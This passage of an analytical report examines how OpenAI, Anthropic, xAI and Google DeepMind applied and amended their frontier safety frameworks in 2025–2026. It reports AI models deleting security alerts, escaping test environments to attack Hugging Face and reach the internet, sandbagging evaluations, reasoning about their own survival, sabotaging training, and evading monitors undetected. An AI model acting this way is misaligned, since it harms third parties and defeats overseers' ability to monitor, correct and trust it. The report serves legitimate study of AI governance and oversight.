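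The appendix is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's position, because it treats a lack of autonomy as one way to meet the misalignment standard and names evaluations of long-range autonomy as the evidence. On that reading, a company that thinks its model lacks autonomy still has to make that case in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI instead cited the model's supposed lack of autonomy as a reason the requirement did not apply.

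Mowshowitz also argued that, even if OpenAI's reading is correct, a company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability should assume that its model has it. OpenAI had followed this principle for hacking, and he praised it for that. For autonomy, however, it treated a lack of evidence as enough to assume that the model lacked the ability. Mowshowitz goes slightly too far when he writes that OpenAI admits it cannot rule out the ability. OpenAI admits that it has no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and has "had to lean on proxy evaluations" such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks on a computer's command line. But it is difficult to see how such proxies could rule the ability out.

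The other test results in the system card are mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. In one simulated attack, the model set off alerts, used a key it found in a log file to delete them, and then finished the task. OpenAI's testers had not foreseen this route. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by the security firm Irregular.

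It is similarly uncertain whether the model would misbehave if it could. OpenAI took its internal monitoring as a sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found low rates of covert behaviour, similar to those of earlier models. But it found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The model scored 0.88 out of 1 when Apollo instructed it to sabotage another model's training, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence than it used to be because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

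The rule applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so the relevant date is when staff began to use the model widely, which may have been well before the launch. This point got little attention in the public argument, and OpenAI gave no such date. Its developers did say, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that the Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its deployment. The framework does not define "large-scale", so OpenAI could have argued that its internal use was too small to count, but it did not do so in the system card or in its reply to Nolan.

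On balance, the charge against OpenAI is strong, though less clear than the one against xAI. The safeguards column has no exception for models without autonomy, the appendix suggests that OpenAI owed a report, and the company's precautionary principle would have required the safeguards even on its own reading. None of this shows bad faith. Outsiders could make the case only because OpenAI had disclosed the weakness of its monitoring, and Mowshowitz pointed out that punishing the company would mean punishing it for making good initial commitments and being honest about not meeting them.

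No outside body was responsible for settling the question before the launch, and no one has publicly settled it since. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July 2026, after further trouble with OpenAI's models, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

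### Scores across many companies

Individual cases come to light when somebody complains, so they are weak evidence of how often companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023 to score the sixteen companies that had signed by 2024, relying only on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

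The study measures whether an outsider could confirm that companies kept their White House commitments. An outsider could not confirm this for about half of what the companies promised. A score of zero does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise, because companies have good reasons to keep their security private and the method cannot distinguish secret compliance from noncompliance. The study excludes xAI because it had not signed the commitments.

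The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers xAI and relies on expert judgment instead of a fixed rubric. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each domain, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. An A counts as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

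Two domains are especially relevant here. "Risk assessment" covers the tests companies have run on their current flagship models and explicitly excludes promises. "Safety frameworks" covers their policies for identifying, analysing and treating risks.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
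| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Each company's two grades are at most one step apart. A company with an excellent policy that hardly tested its models should show a wider gap, and no company in the table does. But the same experts graded both domains, so their impression of a company in one may have affected its grade in the other.

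The index supports the Midas Project's view of xAI. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at the company that connects a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding". It also found gaps in xAI's testing, with no data on whether its models can automate AI research. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in this edition.

The index is not fully independent of the campaigners. The institute itself campaigns for limits on AI, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The seven panellists include Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, whose general counsel was among OpenAI's critics in the Codex dispute. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much any one panellist moved the average.

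The panel ranked OpenAI highest for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers, but the institute recommended that the company evaluate the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after". This recommendation addresses a weakness that the Codex dispute had exposed five months earlier.

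## What companies did when a model crossed a threshold

Frontier companies have also acted on their frameworks, sometimes to their own disadvantage. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added expensive safeguards, kept a finished model off the general market and stopped training runs, often citing their frameworks. The order of events and the reasons the companies gave at the time help to show whether the frameworks influenced these decisions.

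### The first safeguards for biology

Anthropic's policy used to group safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that reached certain capability thresholds needed the ASL-3 standards, one for protecting its weights from theft and one for preventing misuse. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under both, the first time it had applied them. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it decided that it could not rule this out. In one trial, volunteers who planned how to acquire such a weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without the ASL-3 safeguards.

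Anthropic had published its plans for these safeguards, which it called non-binding, in October 2024, seven months before the launch. The plans, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), describe classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time, slower checks on conversations afterwards, and a quick response to new jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. To protect the weights, Anthropic planned to require more than one person to approve access to them and to use fake weights as bait for thieves.

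In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that a version of the classifiers added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. The safeguards were ready in time for the launch, so Anthropic announced no delay.

Anthropic tied its plans for such safeguards to a named threshold well before it had a model that needed them. In May 2025, it used the threshold to decide which of two models launched on the same day would get them. General prudence could explain why a company would want the safeguards, but it does not fully explain these decisions. The rule was somewhat flexible, since eight days before the launch Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders.

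OpenAI made a similar change two months later. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security, according to its own account a year later. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and treated it as High in biology although the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. The June preparations match OpenAI's framework, under which the company starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

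Neither company visibly delayed a launch. If the frameworks had an effect in 2025, it was to get the companies to build safeguards early, as METR had hoped when it proposed such frameworks.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work, because the model was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic stated in the model's system card that this decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

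That explanation fits the policy. The capability thresholds Anthropic describes on its policy page concern weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research, while the worry about Mythos Preview was hacking. An amendment that took effect on 2 April also made explicit that Anthropic may pause development or take similar steps even when the policy does not require them.

The Mythos decision is therefore evidence of Anthropic's caution, but only weak evidence that its framework constrains the company. The framework may have helped indirectly, because a company that routinely tests for dangerous abilities is more likely to notice one that its rules do not cover. But because no rule required the restriction, Anthropic can lift it without violating the framework.

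### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's first pause

It is harder to tell what prompted OpenAI's decisions in 2026, because an accident happened within weeks of a model crossing a threshold. In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym when they broke out of the test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

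OpenAI had protected its public products better than its own laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), later tests suggested that the safeguards on those products at the time would have prevented the attack. The framework had made this imbalance more likely, because its safeguards for High cyber models apply to external release and large-scale internal use, and a hacking test run by researchers fits neither description well.

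OpenAI found a similar blind spot elsewhere in its work that month. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for very long tasks, and the model failed in ways that the usual evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access because of what staff saw the model do, with no threshold involved, and used the failures to build new evaluations.

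After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before. The company said it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

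OpenAI disclosed the full extent of its slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was on hold, and a significant number of workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. A new monitoring system inspected the models' internal activity at every step, using about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. The company wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

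These losses are better evidence of a constraint than anything from 2025, but it is less clear that the framework was the constraint. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but the dates suggest that the two-week pause was. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the pause in July, before the finding about Astra. OpenAI wrote in September that the pause had followed the Hugging Face incident and was used to harden its training systems.

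The framework explains the restrictions on Astra better. Astra had played no part in the attack, but OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to all work on the model, citing the possible Critical rating. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools on 7 August, the day it announced that the model might be rated Critical. OpenAI might have tightened its controls on a strong hacking model that summer anyway, but the possible rating determined which model it restricted first.

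Anthropic faced much the same pressures but did not pause. It argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company supported this argument with a 186-page risk report. Anthropic produces risk reports under its framework, so in this case the framework provided the grounds for continuing. That may have been the right decision if the safeguards were as good as Anthropic believed. But it shows that a company can use its framework to justify continuing even when another company with the same kind of framework pauses.

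Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a *Financial Times* story that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which was behind its framework, at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams as part of streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI replied in August, the day after the report, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

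Both sides describe senior staff who each look after one kind of risk, and they disagree only about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. The framework would not settle the dispute, because it gives the main duties to the Safety Advisory Group. A company could disperse the specialists who prepare the evidence across different teams and still follow the procedure.

### What the framework required at "Critical"

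OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, the first time it gave any model that rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of exploiting known flaws. In tests led by experts, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

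At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards, but the company never halted all work on Astra. From 7 August it stopped only the work that did not comply with the new controls. This satisfied the rule if those controls amounted to a specification of Critical safeguards. If OpenAI was still working them out, some of the work that continued should have stopped. The company wrote on 18 August that it had defined its stronger requirements over the weeks since the July incident and had started to apply them, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were on 7 August.

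The framework requires a halt only for a model that has reached the Critical threshold, so OpenAI could argue that the requirement did not apply in early August, when it could not rule out that its model had done so. But the framework also requires additional safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so the company had to add safeguards, though perhaps not stop.

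The order of events made the halt rule easy to satisfy. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, and announced Astra's Critical rating four days later. By then, it had already prepared its case for continuing. OpenAI therefore never had to follow the halt rule while it had a model formally rated Critical and lacked safeguards it considered good enough.

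On 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards also met the framework's test for release, which requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

Two test results supported the release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models very hard tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of cases, while Astra did not try it in any.

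OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. Six days after the release, OpenAI added that a lack of failures in its alignment tests did not show that the model was reliable in other settings. OpenAI's leadership accepted these remaining risks, as the framework allows.

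The system card also contains OpenAI's clearest statement that the framework required it to act. OpenAI wrote that, given Astra's hacking skills "and ability to act autonomously", the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment". Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period. OpenAI had not applied misalignment safeguards of this standard to GPT-5.3-Codex seven months earlier. The mention of autonomy is consistent with OpenAI's narrow reading of the rule in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, although at the Critical level the framework requires safeguards during development whether or not a model is autonomous.

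OpenAI probably kept to the wording of its framework with Astra, and the framework probably made the company's precautions stricter and earlier than they would otherwise have been. The evidence for both conclusions comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company promised in August to rewrite the framework, but its *Safety* page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

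### The second pause and the turn to safety cases

The controls OpenAI introduced over the summer failed less than a month after the large run restarted. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The automatic shutdown also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, pointed out that the security upgrades made after the July attack had proved insufficient.

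OpenAI attributed this pause to a false assumption in its safety case, the structured argument it had prepared for the training run. No capability threshold led to the pause. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", the company wrote, and it had also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Because the first assumption was false, OpenAI no longer had a sound argument for continuing.

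A safety case can restrain a company in a way that a threshold cannot, because the company may continue its work only while it can defend a stated set of claims. A threshold requires the company to act if a test reveals a dangerous ability, so a weak test or a generous reading of the results lets the work continue. Outsiders who know the claims in a safety case can also see when one has failed. The September claims were concrete enough for a single event to refute them, unlike a promise to minimise risk "sufficiently".

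Fear of scandal may also have contributed, at least to the decision to widen the pause. Condon reports that OpenAI announced the wider pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, while lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. The federal government was not forcing OpenAI to pause, since President Trump said that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

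On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed making this kind of argument routine, writing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and investigating incidents of model misbehavior. At that point the guidelines were a statement of good practice, and OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

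By November some of the ideas had become working rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes training with no live internet access and a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. These reviews address the weakness that the Codex dispute exposed, because they require somebody to justify internal use.

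OpenAI still writes its own safety cases and judges whether they hold. It has also put its strictest rules on training in documents outside the Preparedness Framework, so it could relax them without amending the framework. Accidents led to the two pauses for escaped agents and to most of these rules. When OpenAI set the framework's thresholds, it did not anticipate that the most urgent danger would arise inside its own test and training systems.

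### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. The company clarified in April 2026 that, to meet this threshold, AI must double the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities compared with the pace from 2018 to 2024. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because progress also depends on other factors, such as the supply of computing power.

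In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a reasonable way to handle an unreliable test, because Anthropic did much of what the rule required without waiting for proof that the rule applied.

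On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the current threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not observed the required speed-up from current models. METR had published its own assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic five days earlier.

This finding had few practical consequences under the policy. Since February, the policy has no longer committed Anthropic to pause, and it requires risk reports on all of the company's deployed models, not only those that have crossed a threshold. Anthropic could therefore declare the threshold met and continue much as before, though with a stronger reason to explain itself. The finding would have mattered more under the March 2025 version, which required safeguards beyond ASL-3 if there was a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

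## How companies have changed their thresholds and commitments

Anthropic's November finding had so little effect because the company had rewritten its policy in February. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also revised their frameworks, sometimes within days of a major release. An amendment weakens a framework if it permits something the old text ruled out, and strengthens it if it adds a duty or makes a trigger easier to reach. If the company would have to act the same way under both texts, the amendment only clarifies the framework. Anthropic has called several of its amendments minor or clarifying, but the old and new wording do not always support that description.

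### Anthropic's amendments before 2026

In October 2024, a year after publishing the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and reported some small failures. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer that the policy required.

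Version 2.0, published with the review on 15 October, weakened the policy by loosening two of the rules that Anthropic had failed to meet. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and replaced the numerical buffer with a more general requirement. It argued, plausibly, that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet say how large a buffer should be.

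Version 2.0 also changed the rule for models that could acquire resources and copy themselves. Originally, such a model would have automatically required stronger safeguards. Under the new text, it required only further tests while Anthropic sped up its preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic also made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that can significantly accelerate AI research. It released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week after version 2.0.

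On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its safety policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The old promise would have required it to have tests for ASL-4 ready when it launched Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standards seven weeks later. Anthropic said it made the change because dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, and it promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This weakened the policy, because the company can reconsider its thresholds without producing any new tests. The same version strengthened the policy elsewhere by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build weapons of mass destruction.

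The change with the most suspicious timing was version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. Previously, the only thieves that ASL-3 security did not have to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An amended footnote extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it too weakened the standard, because a security system that a skilled rogue engineer could defeat would have failed the old version and could pass the new one.

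Anthropic defended the change by pointing to its threat model for biological weapons, in which large numbers of people use the model without restrictions. It considered a jailbreak that works on every question more likely to lead to this than theft, and added that few employees could steal the weights. Theft may be less likely, but a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people unrestricted use, and it would take only one employee capable of stealing them. Anthropic's reasoning also did not depend on anything new in May, and the company had revised the policy six weeks earlier without making this change. Outsiders cannot tell whether Opus 4 could have launched on time under the old wording.

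### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic still described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. It replaced the whole text on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 (2026), the company set out measures it thought the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

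The new policy centres on a three-column table that lists four capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plans, and its recommendations for every frontier developer. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do. For models that help people with basic training to make known biological or chemical weapons, the plans and recommendations are nearly the same. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects to meet the industry standard.

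Anthropic's plans for itself differ from its recommendations for the industry on AI that automates research. It recommends that a developer of such a system make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its attempts to break its own safeguards, and publish reports. These measures would be useful, but they don't require Anthropic to delay a model until it can make the argument it recommends to others.

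Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the highest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

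Anthropic had left its highest safety levels largely undefined, and it could have defined them loosely enough to make compliance easy. It wrote that it had rejected this option because it would undermine the policy's intended spirit. The choice deserves some credit, since outsiders would have found a hidden weakening much harder to notice. But Anthropic also said it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. Two weeks earlier, it had acknowledged that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed the threshold for AI research. Anthropic removed its strongest promise at about the time the promise might have started to constrain it, and this was the largest weakening in any of the three companies' frameworks.

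Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of all its publicly available models together with its safeguards. The report must also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, if they pose significantly more risk than the public ones. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and it must acknowledge a significant risk even when rivals' models create much the same danger. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, it needs approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors. In certain cases, outside experts must review the report. These rules strengthen the policy, because the old one did not require a regular account of the risk from everything the company had released.

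The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic describes as public targets and not "hard commitments". The company has met several of them. By April 2026 it had launched its security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. In October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. The goal was to match the combined findings of the outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks, and Anthropic had been only moderately confident of meeting it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported a further goal, a policy proposal on the speed of AI development. The roadmap gives staff a reason to finish safety and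 security work on time, but a missed goal would not stop a release.

### The appendix on competitors

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their level of protection, and delay until it does. If a rival has merely introduced a single good safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up but need not delay anything.

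If Anthropic and two rivals were all about to develop such a model, and one rival had poor safeguards, Anthropic's promise to delay would not apply, because it would neither be alone in the field nor face only careful competitors. Yet the danger would be greatest in this situation. Anthropic may also go ahead when it is unsure about its rivals, because it must delay only when it has good evidence about them, and it admits that it will often lack the information.

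OpenAI's competitor clause works the other way round, because OpenAI must keep its full safeguards if it is unsure what its rivals have done.

The appendix became more relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic said it expected to develop models with this ability. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If that is right, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a lead.

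### The amendments since February 2026

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in less than five months. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, is the latest of the nine versions METR lists.

| Version | Earlier rule | New rule | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | AI research threshold: with a model's help, one year could bring as much progress as two years did between 2018 and 2024 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI's help doubles the pace of progress | Mostly clarification |
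| 3.1, 2 April | The policy lists cases in which Anthropic will delay | Anthropic may also pause in other cases | Clarification |
| 3.2, 29 April | Anthropic consults the trust on outside reviewers | The trust must approve the reviewers and can request a review | Strengthening |
| 3.3, 26 May | Novel weapons threshold: a model can "significantly help" threat actors cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | A model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts on weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Mixed |
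| 3.4, 8 July | AI research threshold: progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help | It is also twice as fast as the best sustained pace seen without that help | Weakening |
| 3.4, 8 July | All staff with regular clearance see the unredacted Risk Report | At least 200 employees see it, and the others see one with minimal redactions | Weakening |
| 3.4, 8 July | No duty to reveal that the public report has redactions | Anthropic discloses each redaction | Strengthening |

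The April change to the research threshold settled an ambiguity that readers had pointed out. To explain what doubling the pace means, Anthropic described a normal year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain. Anyone who had understood the threshold in terms of researchers' productivity would see the change as a weakening.

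The May change made the threshold for novel weapons harder to meet in one way and easier in another. A model must now let a well-funded team complete work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic also suggested measuring the need for specialists against a world with only the AI models of 2023, so that later models do not raise the baseline.

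July's narrowing of the research threshold matters more. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress but AI researchers keep it at its normal level, progress is twice as fast as it would have been without them. That could have met the April threshold, but it does not meet the July one, because the overall pace is no faster than before. In the changelog to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. It argued that if other factors are holding progress back, the trend may continue rather than accelerate.

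That is a sensible definition of an explosion in AI progress, but a company in this position would still have handed much of its research to AI systems, and a misaligned system could sabotage that research however fast it was progressing. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in sensitive positions, which partly covers this risk.

The amendment, which narrowed the definition of the threshold, took effect a week before 15 July, the date of the models that Anthropic assessed for its next Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the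 threshold and then, on 10 November, that it had. The day before that announcement, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because, since April, the policy has counted a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. This makes the threshold easier to reach and allowed the company to declare a crossing before any single model had demonstrated one.

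Anthropic logs these changes, though not always prominently. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the new thresholds. A smaller change is easier to miss. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise a draft Risk Report, but by version 3.4 the company only had to seek comprehensive internal feedback.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released its o3 and o4-mini models the next day. It rated neither High. But OpenAI had reported in February that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, so it had reason to expect a High rating soon. It gave the first High rating to ChatGPT agent in July.

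The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new version tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons and long-range autonomy to a list of research areas, where a finding does not trigger fixed safeguards. It removed persuasion and left that risk to its usage policies and its rules on how models should behave. OpenAI had never rated a model above medium for persuasion, so removing it had no immediate effect on any release. The removal still weakened the framework, because a future model's dangerous ability to manipulate people could no longer trigger any action under it.

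OpenAI also reduced its four risk levels to two. Previously it rated each risk low, medium, high or critical, and it could release a model only if the score with safeguards in place was medium or lower. It now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The "medium" level had loosely described how much danger could remain after the safeguards, and OpenAI did not replace that description, although it may have been right that the lower levels had little use as labels for models.

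The competitor clause, also new in this version, weakened the framework too, since the 2023 text gave OpenAI no such ground for lowering its requirements. But the new version also strengthened the framework by introducing the Safeguards Report and requiring protection against misalignment. Ten months later, critics accused OpenAI of breaking the misalignment requirement with GPT-5.3-Codex. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework again.

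### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. The first version, published in May 2024, listed dangerous capabilities and several levels of protection but did not match the levels to the capabilities. The second version, published on 4 February 2025, recommended a level of security for each capability and added an approach to models that might deceive their operators. It came out a day before Google made Gemini 2.0 generally available and about a week before the French summit.

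That version strengthened the framework by connecting thresholds to safeguards. But Google DeepMind presented the security levels as recommendations for the whole field, and argued that some protections would do society little good unless other developers adopted them too. Anthropic made the same argument a year later and drew far more criticism, probably because it had first promised more.

In version 3.0 of its framework, dated 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework five months earlier, so the companies evidently disagree about whether these frameworks should cover it. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.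 Both changes strengthened the framework and followed the August release of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose test results had reached the company's early warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the rule allowing the company to compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models weakens the framework.

### The argument over Anthropic's rewrite

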